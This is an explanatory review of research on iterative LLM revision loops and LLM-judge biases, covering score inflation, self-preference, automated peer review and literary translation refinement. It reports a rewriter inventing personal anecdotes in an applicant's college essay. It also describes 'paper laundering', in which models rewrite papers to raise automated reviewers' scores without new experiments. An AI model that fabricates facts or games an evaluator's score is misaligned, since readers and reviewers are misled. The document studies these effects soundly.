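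The penalty for expressing doubt also affected choices between answers. GPT-4o picked a correct answer over a wrong one 93.3% of the time when neither had an added phrase, and 88.3% when only the correct one expressed doubt. In another comparison, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers without changing anything else, the share fell to 22.8%. Changes to the judge's prompt reduced the penalty somewhat but did not eliminate it.

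The added phrases hardly affected human readers. Nine people, in groups of three, judged 100 of the answers with a phrase of certainty, a phrase of doubt or neither, and were right 87.3%, 87.0% and 87.3% of the time, respectively. People therefore didn't share the judges' bias against phrases of doubt on this task.

The task is narrow, though, because these readers only had to check answers against a reference. Someone reading a newsletter or a cover letter has no reference answer and may well prefer the more assertive version. The judges are also from 2024 or earlier, and current models may treat hedges differently. The evidence supports the claim that some judges penalise visible doubt even when it's irrelevant, but not that judges in general reward confident prose.

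### Familiar phrasing and predictable text

Stock phrases are the most recognisable mark of text that a model has rewritten many times, but the evidence that judges reward them is weaker than for the other three features. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) defines clichés as "already-written phrases that have lost their impact and originality through overuse" and measures the share of a text's words that belong to them. If "simple yet effective", "thoughtful design" and "underscoring the value" count as clichés, they make up 8 of the 65 words (12%) in the third-round version of the library paragraph. The original has none.

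A proper test would add stock phrases to a text while keeping its length and meaning fixed. For example, a judge could compare "a simple yet effective change" with "an easy change that worked", which has the same number of words and nearly the same meaning. None of the experiments above ran such a test. Researchers have more often studied predictability, reasonably assuming that phrases become stock through frequent use, which also makes them easy for a model to predict.

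Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers to the same request. They measured each answer's perplexity, or how unpredictable it was to the judge, then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and checked how often the judge and the people picked each answer. Most of the judges favored the more predictable answer, and several did so more strongly than people. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which the researchers added as more capable judges, also reacted more strongly than people to differences in perplexity.

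This is only a correlation, so other differences between the answers could explain it, as they could when long essays are compared with short ones. A confused or off-topic answer is hard to predict, and a judge should mark it down. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that unpredictable answers may concern subjects the judge doesn't understand well. Length could also play a part, since the earlier words of a long answer make the later ones easier to predict.

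Other work suggests that predictability explains only part of a judge's choices. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that compared answers in different languages, and found a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 between the judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Squaring those figures shows that the difference in perplexity accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When a Chinese and an English answer were equally predictable, the judge still tended to favour the English one.

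A judge that favours predictable text may also favour its own writing, even without recognising it, because a model writes by choosing words that it finds probable. Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. They couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities, but most of the open models treated their own answers and other models' answers much alike once the difference in perplexity was the same. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) disputes this explanation. Among the most predictable answers, judges still favoured their own on a coding test (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 would mean no self-preference), but hardly at all on health questions (1.03). The coding ratio rose to 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its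 own. Self-preference also depends on the task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) gave four mid-tier models corrections to their own drafts that a program had already verified. The models rejected 15.3% of the corrections, and other models rejected 20.4% of the same ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who know model-written text well tend to notice stock phrasing and may dislike it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), such users explained how they told AI articles from human ones. Characteristic words and phrases came up in 53.1% of their explanations and a lack of originality in 23.7%, with readers describing the writing as "safe" and without surprises. Readers can notice a phrase without marking the text down for it, but these readers also said they were bored.

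The experts in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* criticised repetition, overwriting and an affected voice, which lay readers mentioned less. But when the AI passages came from a model further trained on high-quality books, the experts preferred the AI version 62.2% of the time, and lay readers preferred it 68.9% of the time.

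## Why scores can rise while readers see no improvement

Some judges give a text a higher score after someone adds padding, headings or a claim of polish and changes nothing else. These preferences are often small, but a revision loop applies them again and again. The usual argument for how this drives scores away from quality has four steps:

1. The judge rewards some feature of a text apart from its quality.
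2. The rewriter responds by adding more of that feature.
3. Over several rounds, the amount passes the point where it serves readers.
4. The judge's score therefore rises more than the quality does.

In an invented example, each round of rewriting adds one unit of reflection to the end of a personal essay. After a units have been added, the judge's score is 6 + 0.8a, which rises with every round. The readers' score is 6 + a − 0.25a², which rises at first and then falls, because readers like some reflection but eventually tire of it.

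| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Readers | 6.0 | 6.75 | 7.0 | 6.75 | 6.0 | 4.75 |

The judge's scores are almost exactly right after one round but wrong by more than five points by round 5. Testing it only on originals and first revisions would therefore make it look reliable.

Scores can rise faster than quality even if the text never gets worse. If readers' ratings rose by 0.3 points a round while the judge's rose by 0.8, the essay's final ratings would be 7.5 from readers and 10 from the judge. The third step is needed only for the more serious case, in which the score rises while the text gets worse.

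### Twenty-three essays and twenty-three readers

Pan and colleagues made this problem well known with their college essay loop, in which one model both rewrites and scores the essays. The essays came from a public collection gathered in 2019, so it is very unlikely that a language model wrote any of them. After the researchers removed passages about particular colleges and anything that could identify the writer, 23 essays remained.

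The judge, the rewriter and the readers all used the same rubric, which had four items marked from 1 to 10, namely style, depth of reflection, detail, and conventions (grammar and punctuation). The readers and the judge also gave an overall mark. The rubric describes what each band of marks requires. For example, the top band for detail mentions "metaphoric language", and the top band for style requires writing that is "honest" and natural.

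Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the rewriter and the judge could see, giving each either one or three. They ran all 23 essays through each of the four combinations for five rounds, which produced 92 chains per model.

They hired 23 readers through the freelancing site Upwork at $25 an hour. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Each first did a trial round on essays of known quality. Three readers marked each essay. No reader marked two versions from the same chain, so none could reward a version for improving on the previous one.

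With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the readers' and levelled off, while the readers' marks fell in the last round. Conventions was the only item on which both sets of marks kept rising. On the other three, readers saw no further gain after the first round or saw the essays get worse in the last few rounds.

The likely reason is that a rewriter eventually runs out of grammar to correct but can always add another sentence of reflection. The prompts also required the judge to suggest improvements even to a well-written essay and the rewriter to make real edits instead of copying, so good essays had to change too.

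GPT-4 did better. Its judge's scores still outpaced the readers' in the middle rounds, but the readers' scores were rising at the end, so the essays had probably improved. The judge overstated the gain but got its direction right, at least over five rounds. Two models are too few to show that stronger models inflate scores less, and Pan and colleagues leave that question open.

One of their GPT-4 chains shows how a judge's scores can rise. The original is about 280 words of plain, rather clumsy advice on being happy. The judge asked for personal anecdotes and more creative expression, and repeated or extended those requests in later rounds.

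| Round | Some of what the rewriter added | Style | Depth | Detail | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (original) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | Metaphors of a butterfly and tinted glasses | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | A bad semester in "my college years" and a line from Seneca | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | A best friend called Lisa, a lawyer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | "the soft velvet of material comforts" | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
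| 5 | "a symphony ready to be played on the strings of our minds" | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The essay grew to about 500 words. The rewriter had no information about the writer's life, so it made up both the semester and Lisa. In an application essay, those are false statements about the applicant. The judge still gave the result 10 for style, although honest writing was one of the criteria in its rubric. Pan and colleagues don't print the readers' marks for this essay, so we don't know how far readers disagreed with the judge.

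The problems in the GPT-3.5 essay about the choral speaking team were less obvious. The reflection that the rewriter had added at the end grew from two sentences in round 2 to five in round 5. In round 4, the rewriter also cut the writer's closing joke, which revealed that the team did reach the top three. The final essay still includes the leader's promise of a top-three place but leaves out whether the team achieved it. The judge still gave the last two versions 9 and 8 for depth.

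### The same judge without the history

Pan and colleagues had a copy of the judge score the essays one at a time. It used the same model and rubric but was given no earlier versions or comments, and its scores had no effect on the loop.

If the GPT-3.5 judge inside the loop overrated the late versions because of their style, its copy outside the loop should have overrated them too, since it was the same model scoring the same text. But the copy's scores stayed close to the readers', so something in the loop's history must have raised the scores of the judge inside it.

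The inflation therefore has two possible parts:

judge's mark in the loop = q + b + c

Here q is the mark that readers would give, b is a bonus for features of the text itself, and c is a bonus that depends on the history. The judge in the loop gives q + b + c and the copy gives q + b, so b is the copy's mark minus the readers', and c is the judge's mark minus the copy's. For GPT-3.5, b was small and c made up most of the gap between the judge's marks and the readers'. Experiments that add one feature to a text and score it afresh measure only b. The first step of the argument, that the judge favors something other than quality, doesn't explain most of the gap.

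With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks diverged clearly from the readers' when the rewriter and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Shared context, where the rewriter and judge see the same earlier versions and comments, thus mattered more than the amount of context. But each of the four combinations had only 23 essays, and a real gap can easily fail to reach significance in a sample that small.

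It is unclear why shared context should matter. Pan and colleagues suggest that as the shared conversation grows, the instructions that separate the two roles make up less and less of what the model reads, so both roles settle on the same misreading of the rubric. The model can't always misread the rubric this way, because the copy was the same model and didn't.

The printed comments suggest that the judge was also rewarding revisions for following its earlier comments. In the choral speaking chain, it praised the second revision for including "a deeper reflection on the broader implications", which it had requested a round earlier. A judge that sees its past comments can give credit for following them even when readers, who judge only the essay, see no improvement. But this explanation predicts inflated scores whenever the judge sees its past comments, and the gap was not significant when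 the judge saw three rounds and the rewriter saw one.

### Whether the rewriter needs a judge's hint

As van Nuenen's plain "rewrite" prompt showed, a rewriter can add a favoured feature without any sign that a judge will reward it.

The drift can also continue without a judge, even after the rewrites stop helping. In a test for *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model repeatedly refined its answers with nothing to reject a bad refinement. The answers got wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. With a judge, later versions won more consistently, so in that set-up the judge seems to have restrained the drift more than it caused it.

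The cleanest test removes the comments and keeps everything else the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) did this for a task far from essay writing, converting images of tables into HTML. With tables, a program can score each version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version and then revised it seven times, each time using a score and a list of errors from the same model acting as judge.

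On 476 financial tables, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772. In a control run on 99 of these tables, the rewriter received no comments, only a general instruction to improve its last version. Accuracy fell by the same amount, and Kim put the contribution of the comments at 0.0001. The rewriter left the table unchanged in 54% of rounds with comments and 84% without them.

Kim describes one kind of damage that resembles stylistic drift. The financial tables put section labels in an ordinary cell of the first column. The judge marked this as an error that hid the table's hierarchy, and the rewriter turned the label into a full-width header. That follows a convention the model learned elsewhere, but it is wrong for these tables. Some tables broke even when the judge had identified no specific problem. Kim concludes that an open-ended instruction to improve, without saying what to preserve,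 is enough to cause serious damage.

In loops without the judge's comments, telling the rewriter to keep the previous version unless the picture clearly supported a change reduced the share of badly damaged tables from 3.6% to 0.8%. This benefit did not appear reliably in a smaller test that included the comments. That suggests comments can lead a rewriter to disregard such an instruction, though Kim treats the result as exploratory.

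These results come from one task, and tables have a right answer in a way that essays don't. The average loss did not reappear when Kim later reran the loop, so the finding about badly damaged tables is firmer.

The claim that the rewriter adds what the judge rewards is thus only partly right. Style drifts in general without any request from the judge, but specific additions may depend on one. In the happiness essay, the rewriter added the college semester after the judge's feedback called for anecdotes, and added Lisa after the feedback called for more of them.

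### Papers polished for automatic reviewers

Most of the recent evidence comes from academic peer review, where conferences have begun to try out language models as reviewers. This gives authors a reason to polish their papers for the model, and some can do so for a few dollars or less.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested what they call "paper laundering", in which a model rewrites a paper to raise its review score without running new experiments. They took 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and gave a model each paper's source file and an automatic review. The model rewrote each paper once, for about $0.25. They ran the test with all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriters (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three judges (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The average score rose by 0.45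 on a scale from 1 to 10.

A count of the changed words showed more emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", but also more hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". Belem and colleagues found the opposite when models paraphrased scientific sentences, which mostly came out more certain. The rewriter may have added hedges because the automatic reviews flagged overclaiming, or because it moves each text toward the usual style of its genre, and research papers hedge a lot. Some edits changed more than the wording, but Baumann and colleagues describe these as mostly invented interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

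The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity between the embeddings of their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529.

There is strong reason to suspect score inflation, but no readers scored the rewritten papers to confirm it. Baumann and colleagues accept that a model can make a paper easier to read, but they object that nobody oversaw these rewrites and that the rewrites served the reviewer's preferences. Their concern is fair, though some of the 0.45 could reflect clearer writing that a human reviewer would also have welcomed.

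In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph and was meant to leave the content unchanged. When it had polished 40% of the text, the average score from a judge built on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The papers' vocabulary and sentence patterns had mostly moved toward those of papers written entirely by a model.

They also ran a loop in which they revised low-scoring papers according to the judge's comments. The human-written papers' scores rose from 5.66 to 6.02. Polishing without comments raised scores by 0.25, so rewording could account for a good part of this 0.36 gain, though the two sets of papers were not the same. Some of the gain might also have appeared without any revision, because a paper can score low when the judge happens to mark it harshly, and such papers would tend to score higher on another reading.

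Li and colleagues studied a related preference, in which their judge gave model-written papers higher scores than human-written papers on the same topics. For the 15 pairs where the judge favoured the model's paper most strongly, readers preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the model's in 33.3%. Picking the most extreme pairs makes the disagreement look larger than it is overall. The model's papers were shorter, so length doesn't explain their higher scores.

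The loop in *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in length to Pan and colleagues'. Over five rounds, a model revised 30 ICLR papers, most of which had been rejected, and could run new experiments as well as edit the text. The judge had no memory of earlier versions, reviews or scores, which should remove the history bonus, c. As a check, a separate automatic reviewer from Stanford also scored every version, and the rewriter never saw its comments.

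The average score for each paper's best version rose from 5.37 to 6.53 with the judge in the loop, a gain of 1.16. With the Stanford reviewer, which was outside the loop, it rose from 5.50 to 6.15. That gain of 0.65 is a little over half the judge's, though the two may use the scale differently.

Choosing the best version inflates both numbers. If a paper's five revisions were all equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest score would average about 0.47 above the true value. Vats and colleagues take the rise in the outside reviewer's scores as a sign that the papers improved. New experiments are more than a change of style, but the outside reviewer is also a language model and may give high scores to the same prose.

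The control condition supports the idea that a judge steers the loop. When the rewriter got a fixed self-review prompt each round instead of fresh comments, the same judge's scores for its papers rose substantially less.

Scores in such loops tend to rise most on criteria that depend on wording. Over 12 runs of *HLER* (2026), a system that produces economics papers, the average score from the system's own reviewer rose from 4.8 to 6.3, with clarity up 2.1 points and novelty up only 0.3. *APRES* (2026) uses a similar loop to measure how helpful an automatic review was, a method that works only if a higher score means a better paper.

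### Three explanations and a crossed experiment

The evidence so far fits three accounts of why scores and style rise together. In one, the judge's comments and scores steer what the rewriter adds. The weaker gains in Vats and colleagues' control condition and the appearance of Lisa both support this account.

Another explanation is that the rewriter moves any text toward its own style, which the judge happens to score highly. The stories that models rewrote without a judge support this, as do Kim's tables.

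The remaining possible explanation is that training gave the rewriter and the judge the same stylistic preferences. If one developer's training process shapes both how a model writes and which writing it scores highly, the drift will start without a judge, and the judge will still reward it. Baumann and colleagues found a hint of this, since the GPT judges raised their scores for GPT's rewrites more than Claude did.

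That hint is weaker than it looks. Write S(i, j) for the rise in judge j's score when rewriter i has revised the text. A preference by A's judge for A's rewrites and by B's judge for B's rewrites shows up as

[S(A, A) − S(A, B)] − [S(B, A) − S(B, B)]

Suppose model A's rewrites gain 1.5 points from judge A and 0.9 from judge B, a difference of 0.6, while model B's rewrites gain 0.8 from judge A and 1.2 from judge B, a difference of −0.4. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 1.0, a clear bias toward the judges' own models. If B's rewrites had instead gained 1.4 from judge A and 0.8 from judge B, the result would be 0, because judge A would be scoring both models' rewrites 0.6 points higher than judge B does. Baumann and colleagues used only GPT rewriters, so they have the first difference but not the second, which a Claude rewriter would have supplied.

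A fully crossed experiment would pair each of three rewriters with each of three judges from the same three developers, and would also run each rewriter without a judge. In half of the judged chains, the judge would see only the latest version, and in the other half, rewriter and judge would share the full history. That makes 21 conditions, three without a judge and 18 with one.

The scoring should happen outside the loop. Each of the three judges would score the first and last version from every chain, with no history and no clue about which was which, and readers would do the same. The three accounts predict different results:

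| If this were the whole cause | The chains would show this |
|---|---|
| The judge's comments | Little drift without a judge, and different drift under different judges |
| The rewriter's habits | The same drift from one rewriter under any judge or none |
| A taste shared by one developer's models | The largest rise in score when rewriter and judge come from the same developer |

All three explanations could be partly true, and the design would estimate how much each one contributes. It is also feasible. With 23 essays there would be 483 chains, and having three readers rate each original and final version would take 1,518 ratings, fewer than the 2,800 or more that Pan and colleagues collected.

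The shared-context half would also fill a gap in their study. They used the same model as rewriter and judge in every chain, so their results can't show whether a shared history inflates scores when the rewriter and judge come from different developers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how websites rewrite pages to suit AI search engines, warns that circularity is worst when one model does both the writing and the scoring, and recommends using a different model family for each.

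That precaution would help only if models from different developers favor different styles. If developers train on similar text and similar ratings, every judge may approve of every rewriter's drift, and the formula above would give zero. Baumann and colleagues found that automatic reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Li and colleagues found the same preference for DeepSeek's papers when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 were the reviewers. A crossed experiment without human readers could miss a preference that all the models share.

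## When revision makes a text better

Revision often helps, and even the library paragraph came out with better grammar. But if judges from every developer approve of the same drift, their scores can't show that a revision loop has improved a text, even if all the scores rise. Telling improvements apart from padding requires a standard that doesn't depend on a judge.

### Genuine gain

A genuine gain is an improvement that an outcome test or blinded readers can confirm. An outcome test checks whether the text does its job, such as whether a program passes its tests or a reminder about unpaid fees brings in more money. Readers shouldn't know which version came last, because they might expect it to be better.

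If q is the mark that readers would give a text, the genuine gain after t rounds, over many texts, is

G = average of [q(vₜ) − q(v₀)]

Improvement always means a gain over the starting text, so a loop that loses a point in one round and regains it in the next has not improved the text, even though the score rose in the latest round. If the judge's average score rises by 3 points while the readers' average rises by 1, one point is real improvement and the other two are score inflation.

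An employer may reject a letter full of spelling mistakes, and a clumsy safety notice may leave people unsure what to do. Under this definition, polishing a text improves it if readers who don't know which version came first prefer the smoother one, even if the revision added no facts. Pan and colleagues' readers, for instance, kept raising their marks for grammar and punctuation.

The definition doesn't specify whose preference counts. The newsletter editor and the branch manager could pick different versions of the library paragraph, and each would be right for their own purpose.

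A harder problem is that readers can prefer a text for its polish without noticing what it lost in revision. Readers cannot tell from the two library paragraphs whether the desk or the school holidays reduced late returns. When a text makes factual claims, an evaluation needs to check those claims as well as measure readers' approval.

### Self-Refine's gains

Madaan and colleagues made the best-known case for revision in 2023 with Self-Refine. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, give its gains as 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task.

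The range is that wide because the tasks were so different. In one of Madaan and colleagues' examples, the model comments that its reply to someone who wants to play table tennis gives no information about the game, then writes a more engaging one. In another, it makes a program more efficient. Timing a program can confirm that it runs faster, but only readers can confirm that a reply is more engaging, and a judge that prefers longer replies might rate a reply as more engaging even if it isn't.

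These are also results for early chatbots, whose first drafts probably left more room for improvement than those of later models.

### What professional translators saw

Literary translation provides the strongest recent evidence that revision helps, because professional translators assessed the results. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models translate long literary texts from English into Czech, German, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and from Japanese into Chinese. The models then revised their own translations up to four times. In all but one comparison, the reviser saw the original text as well as the draft.

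For most comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored translations from 0 to 100 by listing errors and weighting them by severity. The most reliable method was to translate long passages, then revise about a sentence at a time with a plain request for a better version. With that method, all nine models' scores rose by 1.9 to 7.0 points after four rounds, and each model had made more than half of its gain by the second round.

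Translators then assessed four of the models on the whole test set, more than a million translated words. The table shows how the ratings changed after revision with the plain request. Accuracy means that the translation conveys the meaning of the original. The overall rating has its own formula and is not an average of the other columns.

| Translator and reviser | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
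|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Fluency and style improved for every model, so the gains are genuine by the definition above, though most are in polish. Accuracy improved only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose first drafts scored 58.8, compared with 72.9 to 77.5 for the other models. Revision may correct meaning mainly when the first draft has many errors, but one model is weak evidence for that.

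Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better fluency. Their automatic scores support this, but for the three stronger models, the translators' ratings rose more for style and terminology than for fluency. Those models' first drafts already scored about 89 to 92 for fluency, which left less room to improve.

In a smaller test, translators compared 200- to 300-word passages from DeepSeek-V3's first drafts and fourth revisions, shown in random order. They preferred the revision's fluency in 76.5% of cases and the draft's in 2.0%, and called the rest ties. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50.0% of cases and the draft in 15.7%.

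That preference for the revision's accuracy seems to conflict with the slight fall in DeepSeek's accuracy rating, partly because the smaller test covered only German and Spanish. Excluding ties, translators preferred the revision's accuracy in 37 of 40 Spanish passages but only 14 of 27 German ones. A smoother translation may also seem more accurate than it is.

### Repairing errors or replacing the style

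A human editor checking a translation usually fixes mistakes with as few changes as possible. To find out whether models revise this way, Tan and colleagues had a strong translator, DeepSeek-V3, and a weak one, Qwen2.5-14B, each revise its own drafts and the other's. These are the automatic judge's scores.

| First draft by | Revised by | Score of draft | Score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
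| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 85.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 65.1 |

Qwen's revision lowered the score of DeepSeek's draft by almost ten points, although a reviser that corrected only the mistakes it recognised should have left a good translation mostly alone.

The attractor formula, l = I / (1 − s), can be applied to these scores. The two drafts start 20.9 points apart. DeepSeek's revisions narrow the gap to 4.2 points, which gives a slope s of 0.20 and an attractor at about 88. Qwen's revisions narrow it to 10.8 points, which gives a slope of 0.52 and an attractor at about 65. Each attractor is close to the score of that model's own first draft (85.7 and 64.8). A line can be fitted through any two points, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it matches Tan and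 colleagues' conclusion that revision moves a translation toward the reviser's usual output while the draft limits the shift.

They also measured the probability DeepSeek assigned to its own translations before and after revision. When the model was not shown the original text, revision raised the average log-probability per token by 0.057. When it was shown the original, revision lowered the average by 0.175. The revised text was therefore more probable as prose but less probable as a translation of that particular book.

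They also tested whether models revise by finding doubtful passages, in which case the models should have changed the words they had been least sure of when translating. DeepSeek's confidence in a word predicted whether it would change that word no better than chance. This shows only that the changes weren't concentrated on words the model had been unsure of. They might still have been concentrated on its errors, since a model can be confident and wrong.

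When Tan and colleagues asked DeepSeek to concentrate on accuracy, the judge's accuracy score rose by 1.0 point, whereas it fell by 0.2 under the plain request. The overall score rose less, by 2.3 points instead of 3.6. A writer who cares more about correctness than style can therefore gain some accuracy by asking for it, at least in translation, where the reviser can check against the original.

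Drift toward the reviser's style improves a text when the reviser writes better than the draft's author, and damages it when the author writes better. The same reviser with the same prompt can therefore help one writer and harm another.

### Additions where editors would cut

Revising a person's document is less constrained than revising a translation, because the reviser has no source text to match. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to suggest improvements to 22 public documents, including academic articles, business memos and creative writing. Expert editors did the same for five of the documents.

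The models tended to suggest adding material, while the editors often cut, simplified or reorganised. For a document on planning food for a backpacking trip, Gemini suggested a new section on the joys and challenges of cooking outdoors, GPT-4o suggested recommending vitamins, and an editor suggested condensing two paragraphs under one heading.

The comparison isn't quite even. The models' unfiltered suggestions were similar and often superficial, so the researchers filtered them for variety and kept 5,750 per model, which may have favoured unusual additions. Still, a loop that elaborates by default and seldom cuts will have trouble improving a text that is already too long.

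Gooding and colleagues also found that models struggle to tell their good suggestions from their bad ones. Small errors then build up over successive revisions, and the text moves away from what its author intended.

Human approval also seems to fall over rounds. Gooding and colleagues cite an earlier system, Read, Revise, Repeat, in which people accepted many of a model's edits in the first rounds and fewer later. This fits the translation scores, where most of the gain came early.

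### Twelve versions of ideas, code and maths

Javaji and colleagues studied a longer series of revisions. They had four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) produce a first answer and eleven revisions for 50 scientific ideas, 50 coding problems and 50 hard maths problems. Some runs used vague requests such as "improve it", and others used specific ones, such as requests for more novelty or faster code.

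Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the ideas. When the request was for novelty, the ideas scored higher for originality in the early rounds but became less feasible over time. When it was for practicality, Claude's ideas had nearly perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by the eighth version. No readers checked these scores, so they show only that, in the judge's assessment, a specific request moves a text in the direction asked for.

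Code got worse with repeated revision. The two best coders, Claude and GPT-OSS-20B, had their highest pass rates on the first answer, about 90% for Claude in one set of runs. These rates, which don't depend on a judge's taste, often fell to nearly zero by the fourth version. When the requests were vague, Claude's programs also grew to more than 40 times their original length.

The design of the loop probably explains part of this decline. After the first answer, each prompt contained only the previous answer and the request, not the original problem. A coding problem states what the program must do and often supplies code that it must fit, and the tests still checked for both. Without these requirements in the prompt, a model could easily violate them while tidying the program.

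The ideas grew longer for a similar reason. The first prompt limited each idea to 100 to 200 words, but later prompts didn't repeat the limit. When asked for novelty, Llama wrote final versions that were more than 16 times as long as its first ones but contained hardly any new phrases.

Tan and colleagues had DeepSeek revise its translations with and without the source text. Without the source, DeepSeek had nothing to check its changes against. The judge's fluency score still rose by 2.0 points, nearly as much as with the source, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points instead of 0.2.

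Revising a text within one chat has an advantage over the loop Javaji and colleagues used, because the first request stays in the conversation. Pasting the latest version into a new chat each time is fairly close to their set-up.

In maths, by contrast, most of the newly correct solutions appeared in the last five versions. Across all requests, Claude's share of correct answers rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Asking for a more detailed explanation of each step worked best, with the share reaching 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama by the end. When the request was for a different method, the final share was below about 20%.

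Some of these figures are hard to believe. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, yet it outscored Claude Sonnet 4 on olympiad-level problems that neither model was shown after the first round. A Gemini model graded the answers, given the correct solution and all twelve versions together. It may have credited long, detailed solutions too readily, or mistaken a correct intermediate result for the final answer. Comparing only the final answers with a program, or having a mathematician grade one version at a time, would show whether the scores are right.

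### Whether a closed loop can do more than rephrase

Many people who study revision loops suspect that, without new information, a model can only reword what it has already written. Each version depends on the instruction, the previous version and the model's fixed weights, so a fact missing from all three can get into the text only as a lucky guess. For example, if none of them contains evidence of whether school holidays caused a drop in late returns, rewriting the text won't settle the question.

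But some improvements don't need new facts. The answer to a maths problem follows from the problem, and a model that missed it once may find it on another attempt. Correcting grammar needs only knowledge the model already has. On this view, the claim should hold when a text lacks a fact, but can fail when it lacks a step the model can work out.

DeVilling (2025), in *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash to improve their own answers to four kinds of task over ten rounds. The average change from one version to the next, measured by edit distance, fell from 0.193 in early rounds to 0.087 in late ones. On tasks with a right answer, correctness didn't rise, and the models often tidied up wrong answers without correcting them. In other runs he added one outside check in round 3, such as a calculation or the result of running the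 code. The amount of change then rose by 28% and never fell to zero.

DeVilling calls this pattern the Mirror Loop. It matches the settling that Wang and colleagues saw in paraphrases, but it is evidence less of a text's quality than of how much the text changes. A correct answer should stop changing, and a text can keep changing without getting better. DeVilling's post reports that the outside check made the output start changing again, but not that it led to more correct answers. There were also only about six runs for each combination of model, task and condition, out of 144 in total.

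In a much larger test, *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models improved their answers far more when told what was wrong. It gave 34 models five attempts at each of 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten questions that a good answer should satisfy. With no feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3%, only 1.8 points above its first attempt, and DeepSeek-R1 fell by 0.1 points. When the prompt named the checklist items that the last answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of 79.7 points.

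These were among the strongest models of 2025. They could make almost any improvement pointed out to them, but they mostly couldn't find the faults themselves. The guided scores make the method look better than it is, though, because the same checklist supplied both the feedback and the marks. Lee and colleagues also wrote many of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed item could reveal part of the solution.

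Support engineers' reports show that new queries don't always help either. Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, describe a system that drafts fault reports for telecom equipment from past cases, system logs and manuals. A judge inside the loop marks each draft, and the system queries its sources again to fill the gaps. A separate language model then compared the drafts with engineers' own records, on a scale from 0 to 5. For the 674 tickets that went through all five rounds, the average scores were:

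| Draft | Accuracy | Completeness | Technical depth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.72 | 4.26 | 4.36 | 4.91 |
| Second | 2.65 | 4.34 | 3.86 | 4.93 |
| Fifth | 2.63 | 4.36 | 3.83 | 4.93 |

The reports became slightly more complete but lost technical depth, nearly all of it in the first revision. Feedback from the judge in the loop repeatedly called for wider coverage, and the rewriter tended to replace error codes and settings with general explanation. Accuracy rose for 16.2% of the tickets and fell for 24.8%. The researchers conclude that once a report has used the available evidence, further rounds can only rephrase and expand it.

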